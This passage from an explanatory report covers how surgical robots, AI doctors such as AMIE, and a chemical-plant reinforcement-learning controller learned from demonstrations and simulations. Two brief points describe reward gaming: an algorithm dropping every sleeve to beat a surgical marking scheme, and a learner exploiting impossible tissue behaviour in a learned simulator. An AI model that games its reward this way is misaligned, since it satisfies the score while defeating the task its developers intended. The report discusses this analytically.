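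They also published software that can make a real robot repeat the movements from a recorded trial. This requires no learning, but it presumably works only if every object is exactly where it was the first time.

In one exercise, the participant moves six sleeves from pegs on one side of a board to pegs on the other. The collection's marking scheme adds 15 points for each dropped sleeve to the time in seconds, and a lower score is better. This is reasonable for people, who know that the point is to practise moving sleeves. As a reward function it would be seriously flawed, because a dropped sleeve stays where it fell. If moving a sleeve takes 20 seconds, a learning algorithm would score better by dropping all six immediately. That time is realistic, since trials across the three exercises averaged about 145 seconds.

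Madapana and colleagues had similar aims for DESK, which covers peg transfer, an exercise in which the operator picks up an object with one gripper, passes it to the other and places it on a peg. Peg transfer is one of the five tasks in Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, a standard course in keyhole surgery. The team recorded 108 transfers on a real Taurus robot, 252 on a simulated one and 120 on a robot of a different make. They varied the starting positions, labelled failed movements and included the recoveries that followed. They were particularly interested in robots for battlefields and disaster areas, where training data is scarce.

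The experiments tested recognition of seven gestures, and no robot learned to do the exercise. A model trained only on the simulated robot correctly identified 55% of the real robot's gestures, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Adding 3% of the real data raised its accuracy by 34%, closing much of the large gap between recognizing simulated and real gestures.

By then, robots were also learning to do peg transfer. *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer* (2020) reported in its full title that a robot could exceed humans' speed, accuracy and consistency when calibrated with deep learning, which corrected the robot's errors about its own position. Surgical training supplied the exercise, a cheap and familiar test with an obvious definition of success.

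### How a robot learned to tie knots

In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)* (2024), Kim, Zhao and colleagues used behavioural cloning to teach a da Vinci Research Kit to lift tissue, pick up a needle and pass it between grippers, and tie a knot. One person recorded 224 demonstrations of the first task, 250 of the second and 500 of the third. The policy received four images, two from the surgical camera and two from small cameras on the instruments, and predicted a short sequence of movements for both arms.

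The main obstacle was that the robot's joint sensors can be off by up to 5 centimetres when measuring an instrument's position. Surgeons hardly notice the error because they watch the screen and correct their movements as they go. A policy trained to send the gripper to specific coordinates failed every task.

The researchers trained the policy to predict changes in position instead. Let $p_t$ and $R_t$ be the gripper's measured position and orientation now, and let $\hat{p}_s$ and $\hat{R}_s$ be those the operator commanded for a later moment $s$. The policy learned to predict

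$$\left(\hat{p}_s - p_t,\;\; R_t^{\top}\hat{R}_s\right)$$

where the first part is the change in position and the second is the change in orientation. If the sensors place the gripper 3 centimetres too far left, the error affects both $\hat{p}_s$ and $p_t$, so the subtraction removes it.

With this change, the robot lifted a rubber sheet standing in for tissue in every test, passed the needle in all 9 attempts and tied 18 of 20 knots. Without the cameras on the instruments, it tied only 4 of 20. Surgeons don't normally use such cameras, and JIGSAWS has no images from them.

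Kim and colleagues suggested that robots could learn directly from archives of real operations, since their method tolerates the archives' inaccurate measurements. But their results suggest that a robot trained on ordinary surgical recordings might struggle to judge depth.

### Eight pig gallbladders

Surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year in the United States. To take one out, they first have to close and cut two tubes, the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do this step on gallbladders taken from pigs. The robot had to grasp the gallbladder, then put three clips on each tube and cut it. It also had to return its instrument to a set position after every clip and cut, which made 17 tasks in a row.

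Errors accumulate over a sequence this long, as they do for a program that imitates a pilot, so the system has two policies. The upper policy takes the images and outputs an instruction in words. This is usually the next task, but if something has gone wrong it is a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower policy turns the instruction and the images into movement.

The system learned from about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, some 20 hours in total. Hansen, Kim and colleagues later published these demonstrations in *ImitateCholec* (2026). To reuse the tissue, the team used clips that didn't lock and stopped most cuts before the scissors closed, then edited the recorded movements so that the scissors appeared to shut.

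Many of the demonstrations show recoveries from mistakes. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the operators deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then corrected the error. This supports the idea that records of corrected mistakes are valuable. It also shows that developers can stage the mistakes themselves instead of collecting them from students.

The robot succeeded without human intervention on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen before. That is a strong result for such a long sequence, but with only eight trials, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 63%. The tissue also had no blood flow and didn't move with breathing. In preparing the training data, people first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible, which is a difficult part of the real operation, and excluded about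 10% of specimens for abnormal anatomy. Axel Krieger, the senior researcher, called the work "a proof of concept" in comments published by The Robot Report.

Two research assistants with no clinical role recorded the gallbladder demonstrations for SRT-H after a surgical resident had trained them. The resident's teaching therefore reached the robot through people who were learning the procedure only to produce data. Some press coverage described a much closer link with surgeons than there was. Electronics360 reported that SRT-H learned by watching videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons, and heise online's *Surgical robot learns from videos to perform surgical procedures* said that SRT-H's predecessor learned from operations on people.

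### A bigger collection and a more general robot

The Johns Hopkins robots learned one task or procedure at a time. General-purpose robots have improved by learning from many machines and tasks at once. To make this possible in medicine, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 780 hours of video and matching robot movements from more than 50 institutions for *Open-H-Embodiment*. The recordings cover 20 types of robot and include ultrasound scans and endoscopy as well as surgery.

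The team trained GR00T-H, a policy that takes images and a written instruction and produces movements, on 601 hours of real surgical work, starting from a general robot model made by Nvidia. The training took 32 processors a day and a half, which must have cost little compared with collecting the data. Before each test, the team trained the model further on a small set of demonstrations of the task.

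They tested suturing in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. One test used pork belly and divided a suture into 29 steps. GR00T-H attempted each step separately ten times and succeeded 64% of the time on average. It picked up the needle and completed the final knot-tying steps every time, but it succeeded only 2 and 3 times out of 10 on the two steps that involved cutting the thread.

If the steps succeed or fail independently and the robot can't retry them, its chance of finishing a suture is the product of all 29 success rates, which is far below their 64% average. The two cutting steps alone reduce the chance to 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Eight other steps that Nelson and colleagues list as weaker, with success rates from 30% to 80%, bring it down to about 1 in 4,500, and the remaining steps would lower it further.

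The other test was closed-loop, so the robot had to carry on from its own results. It used a silicone pad and had only five stages, from picking up the needle to tying the knot. GR00T-H completed all five in 5 of 20 attempts. It completed the first two stages every time, but completed the third, pushing the needle through the pad, in only 12 attempts. Three other models never completed all five stages.

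These results would be poor for a surgeon, but the comparison between models is encouraging. In tests of individual stages, GR00T-H averaged about 73% after training on all six hours of suturing demonstrations, compared with about 37% for the Nvidia model it started from. With a third of the demonstrations, it did about as well as a specialised model trained on the same amount. Broad surgical data therefore helps when demonstrations of a particular task are scarce, as they usually are.

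### Simulators that learn from video

A conventional surgical simulator uses equations that programmers wrote for tissue, thread and instruments. Nelson and colleagues also trained a simulator, Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, that learned from recordings what usually happens next. It takes one image $o_t$ and the next 12 movements, and generates 12 images:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{o}_{t+12}) = W(o_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+11})$$

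where $W$ is the learned model. The last generated image becomes the starting point for the next 12. A policy can look at these images and choose its next movements, so in principle it can practise an operation without a robot or any tissue.

To test the simulator, the researchers gave it the movements from recordings it hadn't seen and compared its images with the real video for 72 frames, or about seven seconds. The images stayed close to the real ones for bench exercises but were less accurate for tissue, which bends, reflects light and hides the instruments.

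Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that matching pixels is a weak test. An image may look nearly right while the needle is on the wrong side of the thread. A learning algorithm could also exploit impossible tissue behavior, much as it exploits errors in a conventional simulator.

The team used an earlier simulator of this type, built for one robot, to choose between versions of GR00T-H before spending time on real tests. Each version performed the task in generated video, and another model judged whether it had succeeded. Previous work had found that these judgements correlated strongly with success on the real robot. The team needed the simulator because a policy's error on recorded demonstrations doesn't reliably predict how well it will perform, as in Lee's drone experiment.

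Nelson and colleagues mention that a surgeon's console, rather than a policy, could supply the movements. Surgeons might then train in simulators developed for robots, much as NATS adapted its digital twin to assess recruits. For now, the generated tissue is probably not reliable enough to teach anyone how real tissue responds.

### How little came from training surgeons

Open-H's inventory makes it possible to check where its recordings came from:

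| Setting | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on patients | 499 | 64% |
| Bench exercises and models | 119 | 15% |
| Computer simulation | 84 | 11% |
| Tissue removed from the body | 75 | 10% |
| Experiments in living bodies | 3 | under 1% |

CMR Surgical, a British company, supplied 489 of the 499 hours of recorded operations. Its recordings show surgeons using the company's Versius robot to remove gallbladders, prostates and wombs and to repair hernias. CMR also supplied about 11 hours of peg transfer recordings.

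Standard skills exercises such as peg transfer and needle threading account for 25 hours, or 3% of the collection. Surgical training contributed less than this, because researchers often do these exercises themselves to produce data. Even if every bench recording counted as training, the total would be only 15%. Some of the surgeons operating on patients may have been supervised trainees, but those operations were done to treat patients and would have been recorded without any AI tutor.

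GR00T-H also learned less from real operations, and much more from purpose-made demonstrations, than the hours of recordings suggest. The Versius recordings would have dominated its training, so Nelson and colleagues limited them to about a fifth of it. Another 35% came from recordings that Johns Hopkins made on one type of research robot, including the gallbladder demonstrations.

The inventory does not include JIGSAWS, DESK or the recordings by Rivas-Blanco and colleagues. It also leaves out a study by Sharon and colleagues that is one of the best records of surgeons learning. In their study, eighteen residents with no previous experience of surgical robots did three exercises before, during and after a 26-hour hospital shift, once a month for six months. The residents improved steadily over the 972 trials.

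Such records could become more useful. Nelson and colleagues say that Open-H contains mostly successful demonstrations, and that learned simulators also need examples of failure. Without them, a simulator might show a needle going in neatly even when the robot handled it badly. Trainees often drop needles and break thread. Open-H already includes about nine hours in which non-experts used a gallbladder surgery simulator, with separate sets for failures and recoveries, although GR00T-H did not learn from any simulated surgery. Developers can also stage failures, as the Johns Hopkins team did, but beginners may make mistakes that developers wouldn't think to stage.

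Teaching videos are another possible source of demonstration data. Surgeons publish many videos of operations to teach each other, and *SurgVIL* (2026) aims to expand robots' training with open-source surgical videos. Teaching videos usually lack the instrument measurements that make robotic recordings convenient, but they could become a significant source if researchers can recover the movements from the images.

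One visible legacy of research on grading is gesture recognition, which JIGSAWS was created to develop. To make the Versius operations easier to learn from, the Open-H team labelled the phases and gestures in 500 minutes of gallbladder surgery by hand, then trained a model to label the rest. However, the model identified only 56% of gestures correctly, and it used neither the old recordings nor a grader trained on them.

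Without computer grading of surgeons, researchers would have had fewer early recordings and perhaps a slower start on gesture recognition. But they could still have recorded demonstrations on the da Vinci Research Kit, which came from a clinical product. Neither the AI graders nor the AI tutors that use such measurements to coach surgical students had any surgical skill to contribute.

### Who may reuse a surgeon's recordings

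Research participants generally sign a consent form, as they did in the studies by Rivas-Blanco and colleagues and by Sharon and colleagues. Surgeons doing their ordinary work may have much less say. *Open-H-Embodiment* mentions ethics boards and patient privacy as obstacles to collecting surgical data, but doesn't explain what the patients and surgeons in the Versius recordings agreed to.

Open-H's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt it, including for commercial products, as long as they give credit. A company can therefore use the Versius operations to develop a robot that competes with CMR's or replaces some of a surgeon's work. The licence is irrevocable, so a surgeon who objected later could not rely on the licence to make other companies delete their copies.

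Privacy law gives surgeons limited protection. American health privacy rules protect patients, and they stop applying once a hospital properly removes the information that identifies the patient. Video from inside an abdomen rarely shows who the patient is. In Europe, surgeons have the same protection as pilots for recordings that carry their names, and both lose it once the recordings are anonymous. Otherwise, reuse of the recordings depends mainly on contracts between the manufacturer, the hospital and its staff.

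The manufacturers may therefore have the greatest advantage. Kim and colleagues note that by 2021 surgeons had performed more than 10 million operations with da Vinci robots, and that hospitals often record the video and movements for later review. Nobody has published how much of this material survives or how much Intuitive may use. Intuitive did not contribute to Open-H. If it can use even a small part of these recordings, it has far more demonstration data than any public collection. Nearly all of the recordings come from surgeons who had already finished their robotic training.

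### How far the robots are from patients

Robots that cut bone have followed a surgeon's plan automatically since the 1990s. Bone is rigid, so a scan taken beforehand still shows where it is during the operation. Soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves, and surgeons still control nearly everything when operating on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, puts most commercial surgical robots at level 0, meaning no autonomy, while Nelson and colleagues put them at level 1, robot assistance. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since a person directs the instruments at both levels.

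Experimental systems have gone further in animals. A robot has sewn together sections of intestine in a living pig, using methods designed for that one task. Learned policies that could handle a wider range of work are at an earlier stage. Nelson and colleagues say that GR00T-H can't detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves, and that it must be tested on animals before anyone considers using it on people. SRT-H has completed one step of an operation on dead tissue. None of these papers reports a learned policy cutting or stitching a patient.

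Robots are likely to assist in operations before they perform them. In September 2026, *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* described a system that controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living bodies. It gave a consistently better view than a human assistant, and surgeons reported a lower workload. A badly aimed camera can delay an operation, but it is much less likely than a misplaced cut to injure anyone, and the surgeon can see the problem immediately. Holding the camera is a common first job for surgical trainees, who learn by watching the operation closely, so automating it could take away some of their training.

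## Simulated patients and the training of AI doctors

Much of a doctor's work is conversation, which is not recorded the way a surgical robot records a surgeon's hand movements. Medical schools teach and test conversation skills by hiring people to pretend to be ill. Each actor, called a standardized patient, learns a script of symptoms, history and worries, and gives every student the same answers.

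In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through a series of timed stations. A student might have ten minutes to find out why one patient is coughing, then ten more to explain a new medicine to another. An examiner scores each performance on a checklist or rating scale, with items such as whether the student asked about smoking. Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee introduced the format in 1975 so that a student's result would depend less on which patient and examiner they got. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still the gold standard for assessing clinical competence during training.

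### Patients played by AI

A language model can play the patient if it is given a script and told to reveal only what the doctor asks about. The doctor can be a student or another AI.

*LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024) describes EvoPatient, a system designed to simulate patients for training human doctors. A patient agent and a doctor agent hold repeated conversations, and the system saves useful exchanges for both to draw on later. The patient becomes more consistent and the doctor asks better questions, which makes the patient's training more efficient. Developing this tool for teaching people therefore also produces a better AI doctor.

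The by-product is modest, though, because the doctor agents still struggled to question patients as precisely as an experienced doctor would. The patient agents sometimes answered unfamiliar or trick questions poorly. The evaluation covered qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the script, which don't show whether students learn more.

MedAgentSim, a 2025 system, also serves both purposes. Its agents improve by drawing on past cases, and people can talk to them inside the simulation, according to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey that discusses the system alongside platforms for medical education. A student could therefore practise in the same simulated clinic as the AI doctor. Similar ideas are reaching specialised training. *Agentic AI-driven Immersive Simulation* (2026) cites EvoPatient as a precedent for its virtual training platform for brachytherapy,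 a treatment that places a radioactive source inside the body.

An AI patient needs much less medical skill than an AI doctor because its script includes the diagnosis. Schools could replace every actor with software that cannot make a diagnosis itself.

### Agent Hospital

In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing published Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital for training AI doctors. Simulated residents fall ill and visit the hospital for treatment. The doctor agent can treat thousands of these virtual cases, according to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025).

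*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) describes how the doctors learn. The software stores validated cases in a library. When a doctor agent makes a mistake, it works out a general principle from the correct answer, and if the principle passes a check, the software adds it to a second store. Faced with a new case $x$, the agent answers

$$\hat{y} = f\big(x,\; R_k(x, M)\big)$$

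where $M$ is everything in the two stores, $R_k(x, M)$ is the $k$ items most similar to the new case, and $f$ is the language model. Practice adds to $M$ and leaves $f$ unchanged. What the agent has learned is therefore ordinary text, which a human doctor could read and correct, or an engineer could give to a different model.

The Tsinghua team reported that after treating about 10,000 simulated patients, a doctor agent scored about 93% on respiratory questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on American medical licensing exams. The experience evidently helped it outside the simulation, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from treating real patients.

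Later researchers have built on Agent Hospital with simulations that develop and compare AI doctors. *MedEvoEval* (2026) cites it and evaluates whether doctor agents keep improving over simulated cases. *OpenHospital* (2026), which also cites it, is an arena for developing and testing groups of agents. Tsinghua inaugurated an AI hospital under the same name in April 2025, with plans to try out AI doctors at an affiliated hospital.

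### AMIE, a model that played every part

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) also learned from simulated patients, and Google then tested it with people. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) started with PaLM 2, a general language model, and trained it on 11,450 MedQA questions, some smaller sets of clinician-written text, and about 89,000 transcripts of real clinic visits. The transcripts were full of slang and interruptions and covered a limited range of conditions, so the team had AMIE simulate more consultations.

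For each of 5,230 conditions, AMIE used web searches to write descriptions of imaginary patients. It then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over. It also played a critic, who knew the true diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve. The doctor then started again with the same patient, and the team repeated this cycle twice. Each round of training produced 11,686 conversations.

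The researchers discarded conversations in which the doctor failed to reach an accurate diagnosis. In simplified form, training on the rest means adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$ to achieve

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{\tau} r(\tau) \sum_{t} \log \pi_{\theta}(u_t \mid u_1, \dots, u_{t-1})$$

where $\tau$ is a conversation, $u_t$ is a turn in it, and $r(\tau)$ is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if not. The model learns to give a high probability to whatever came next in the successful conversations. This is behavioural cloning, with AMIE's own corrected performances in place of an expert's.

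AMIE could learn from its own simulated consultations because the critic had the correct diagnosis and the doctor could make several attempts. But this method can also reinforce mistakes. If the model wrongly links a disease with fever in every case, its simulated patients with that disease will tend to have a fever, and the doctor's prediction of fever will match the simulated cases. The web searches reduce this risk. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated patients didn't cover the full range of personalities and backgrounds. AMIE's diagnoses were also worse when a simulated patient had poor English.

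### The blinded exam

Tu and colleagues used the OSCE format to compare AMIE with human doctors. Two OSCE laboratories attached to medical schools, in Canada and India, prepared the actors and most of the 159 scenarios, and a few scenarios came from a British exam. In each scenario, an actor had a text conversation of up to 20 minutes with AMIE and another with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order. The researchers didn't tell the actors which was which.

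Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each listed three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and proposed a plan. Three specialists from a pool of 33 judged each consultation without being told who had conducted it. Their criteria came partly from PACES, a practical exam for qualified doctors in Britain. The actors also filled in a questionnaire that British doctors use to collect patient feedback when renewing their licence.

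The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26. The researchers also measured how often the true diagnosis $d_i$ for scenario $i$ appeared in the first $k$ places of the list:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[d_i \in L_i^{(k)}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of scenarios, $L_i^{(k)}$ is the first $k$ diagnoses, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. AMIE did better for every $k$ from 1 to 10. The doctors listed only about five diagnoses on average, which explains some of the gap for large $k$. It can't explain why AMIE also put the right diagnosis first more often.

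AMIE's advantage came from interpreting the patients' answers rather than from asking the questions. When the researchers gave it transcripts of the doctors' consultations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as when it had questioned patients itself.

The doctors were at a disadvantage because they rarely take a history by text chat and had only two practice sessions. AMIE's replies were also much longer, which may have made it seem more caring. Primary care consists largely of ruling disease out, but only ten scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no new worrying illness, so an AI too quick to suspect disease would have lost few marks.

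A later study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), compared a new version of AMIE with 21 doctors in 100 scenarios, with three visits per patient. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit and 98% at the third, compared with 72% and 81% for the doctors. The scenarios reflected British clinical guidelines, and some marks were for following and citing guidelines, which the new version was built to do. The doctors could consult the guidelines too, but were probably less willing to spend time on it.

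### Consultations by video

Nagda and colleagues gave AMIE a video link because a text exam can't test whether a doctor notices that a patient is limping or short of breath. One part of the system talks, a second plans what to ask, and a third watches and listens for signs of illness. AMIE and ten doctors held video consultations with actors in 100 new scenarios, and could guide the actors through physical tests such as moving a painful joint. Other doctors marked each consultation on a 20-point checklist written for that case.

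AMIE scored 83% overall and the doctors 68%. The biggest gap was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the doctors 47%. The doctors often relied on questions, perhaps because they are used to examining patients in person.

It isn't clear how much the extra examining was worth. A text-only version of AMIE, which couldn't see the patients, diagnosed them about as accurately as the video version did. The examinations counted toward the checklist score but, at least in these scripted cases, seem to have added little to the diagnosis.

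The exam was also limited to signs that an actor could portray. In separate automated tests with video and audio clips, AMIE scored very low on some subtle signs, including 3% on flickering eye movements and 24% on tremors. A doctor on a video call cannot feel a patient's abdomen or listen to the heart with a stethoscope.

### From actors to patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints discussed them with AMIE by text up to five days before an appointment. A supervising doctor watched every conversation and could stop it. The doctor who saw the patient received a transcript and summary. Eight weeks after the visit, reviewers established a final diagnosis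 for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments.

Google built the AMIE used in this clinic on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, without the training that Tu and colleagues describe or any other specialised medical training. The developers adjusted its instructions using doctors' comments and trial conversations with AI-played patients. By 2025, general models had apparently improved so much that AMIE no longer needed the thousands of simulated consultations to gain its medical skill, although simulated patients were still useful for finding faults.

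No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, since at that rate the chance of seeing no stops would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints, and no patient in the study was sent to emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

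Brodeur and colleagues counted three occasions when supervisors stepped in to clarify or correct something, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. *The Lancet* published the study in October, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

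AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate than in the video exam:

| Setting | Right diagnosis listed first | Right diagnosis in first three |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE by video, with actors | 91% | 98% |
| Doctors by video, with actors | 77% | 90% |
| AMIE by text, with real patients | 56% | 75% |

The table overstates the difference between actors and patients, because the video exam came later and used newer models. Diagnoses of real patients are also harder to score. A script has one correct diagnosis and symptoms chosen to fit it, but in about half the clinic cases, the "correct" diagnosis was a doctor's judgement that no test had confirmed.

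The comparison with doctors changed too. Evaluators who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had large advantages, since they could examine patients, read their records and consult AMIE's notes. Because they had access to those notes, the study can't show how well they would have done without AMIE.

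### Does the exam predict the clinic?

The evidence so far suggests that simulated consultations predict some aspects of performance with real patients much better than others. AMIE was polite and thorough, and explained things well to both actors and real patients. Doctors who reviewed the clinic conversations rated them even more highly than reviewers had rated an older version's conversations with actors. Brodeur and colleagues take this as a sign that results with actors carry over to real settings.

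Patients trusted AMIE less than actors did. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. This makes sense, because actors playing patients don't disclose their own medical information. Patients also rated AMIE lower than doctors did on the four measures of communication that both groups scored.

Actors also differ from patients in what they say. Patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely and sometimes come in about something else. In two of the Boston cases, the patient's real concern differed from the one in the clinic's records.

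Written cases raise a similar problem. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that, in one study, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies described by clinicians. The researchers thought it was unlikely to do better with patients, who may leave out important details. OpenAI replied that the test was misleading because it didn't reflect how people usually talk with ChatGPT. Either could be right, since a patient may not mention chest pain but a chatbot can ask about it.

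Checklists have a further weakness when the candidate is an AI. An OSCE tests a few skills and leaves out many that any human student who reaches it already has. In Boston, a supervisor had to correct AMIE by telling a patient that it had placed a past operation in the future. No examiner would think to check whether a medical student knows that a date has passed. Even if high OSCE scores reliably predicted good practice among students, they might be weaker evidence of it for a machine with different gaps in its abilities. The air traffic exam had a similar problem, because it left out skills that the agents lacked.

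A proper test of whether exam results predict performance with patients would need several AI systems that had been through both settings. AMIE is only one system, and it changed between studies. Google Research's *SymptomAI* compared five AI agents that interview users about their symptoms, in a randomised study of 13,917 people. Putting the same five agents through an OSCE would show whether they rank similarly in the exam and with users, though five is a small number for a correlation.

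A trial with Included Health, an American healthcare company, is also comparing AI directly with ordinary care. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February 2026 in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) reported in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that it was still running in August.

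### What came from teaching students

AMIE's developers took an exam format, scripted cases, trained actors and marking schemes from medical education. These influenced development as well as the final tests. While building the video version, Nagda and colleagues had a language model mark simulated consultations against checklists for each case. The full system scored 87% and the talking component alone scored 71%, which helped to show that the other components were useful. This is close to using a marking scheme as a reward function, except that people used the scores to guide the design.

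The first AMIE was also trained directly on exam questions, through MedQA. The published list of training data does not include students' own performances. The model learned from conversations that came from more than 1,000 working clinicians and from its own simulations. Some of the actors playing patients in the 2025 study were medical students.

Other developers also rely on practitioners' records. K Health makes an AI that advises doctors during online urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. K Health co-founder Ran Shaul credits the AI's performance to training on anonymised clinical notes and feedback from everyday care.

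AMIE also did not depend on AI teaching people. Google could have run the same exam even if every medical school still used only human actors and examiners, as the OSCE laboratories in the study did. EvoPatient is the better example of a teaching tool that produced a doctor agent, but there is no public evidence that this agent has treated a real patient.

Recordings of students' OSCEs could still be useful to developers, as the air traffic trainees' exercises could, because many students question the same scripted patient and each gets a mark. But an OSCE ends after a fixed time, so it can't show whether the patient got better, which eventually becomes clear in a clinic.

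## Control-room simulators and plants that run themselves

Operators of a chemical plant or power station rarely see what they control. They read temperatures, pressures and levels on screens and respond by adjusting valves, pumps and heaters, so a computer can reproduce most of the job.

An operator training simulator calculates how the readings would change. For the liquid at the bottom of a heated vessel, it might solve

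$$\rho A \frac{dh}{dt} = F_{\text{in}} - F_{\text{out}} - \frac{Q}{\lambda}$$

where $h$ is the level, $A$ the vessel's cross-section, $\rho$ the liquid's density, $F_{\text{in}}$ and $F_{\text{out}}$ the flows in and out, $Q$ the heat supplied and $\lambda$ the heat needed to boil a kilogram. If an operator opens a steam valve, $Q$ rises, more liquid boils away and the level falls. The simulator solves many such equations together and shows the results on copies of the control-room screens.

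In a start-up drill, the instructor loads a saved state, such as a cold plant after maintenance, and the trainees follow the written procedure to bring it into production. In a shutdown drill, they take a running plant out of production. The instructor can also make a pump fail or a valve stick, freeze the simulation to discuss what happened, and then return to the saved state. In *Recent Trends of Dynamic Simulator Applications and Prospects for OmegaLand*, Kamada argues that inexperienced operators need this practice because they find it hard to choose the right response when a plant behaves abnormally.

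The same features suit reinforcement learning, since a program can wreck the simulated plant without doing real damage, start each attempt from the same state and often practise faster than real time.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

A controller trained in simulation has run part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, developed the controller's algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

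The ENEOS chemical plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points, using steam and waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. According to Yokogawa, two valves in the heating system have to keep the liquid level steady without wasting energy or spoiling the product. Rain or a sudden change in temperature can upset the balance. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

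Most automatic control in such plants uses a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It sets a valve from the error $e(t)$, the gap between a reading and its target:

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_d \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to how big the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Each controller usually follows one reading and moves one valve, so it works poorly when several goals conflict. The plant had also tried a more advanced method that uses a mathematical model to predict the process, but it couldn't automate these valves either.

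Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns more reward without departing far from the previous policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. In simplified form it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left( R(s_t, a_t) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \right)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken, KL measures how much the two policies differ in situation $s_t$, and a smaller $\eta$ makes differences more costly. This keeps one misleading practice run from overturning what the algorithm has already learned. "Factorial" means that it treats each valve's setting as a separate choice. Ten valves with five settings each have nearly 10 million combinations, but only 50 individual settings.

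In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa writes that most applications become stable after as few as 30 practice cycles. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute credits the reward function, which the engineers based on their knowledge of process control.

The engineers tested the trained controller on past records and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months it only recommended settings, which operators typed in if they agreed. This is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level automation scale. On 17 January 2022 the team let it move the valves itself. It ran for 35 days without operators taking over and made no substandard product. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have made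 about 3,360 adjustments in that time.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from nervous operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They didn't need to, and staff now say that people can pick up new know-how by watching it.

The trial ended with a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Over the following year, the controller handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control, as Yokogawa (2023) reported when ENEOS formally adopted it. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years.

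Nearly all this evidence comes from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The 40% figure is a comparison with manual control, so it doesn't show how much of the saving needed reinforcement learning. Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the controller worked after maintenance. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use, while the later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Still, ENEOS is unlikely to have left a bad controller on a production line for four years.

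ENEOS kept its existing protections. Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, and the plant's alarms, and the interlocks that block dangerous actions, work without it. Operators can switch the AI off at any time. It "was never the only safety barrier", says Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS. The AI replaced a tedious manual task, but people still monitor the column and stand by to take over, so the column isn't fully autonomous.

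### Did the AI learn on a training simulator?

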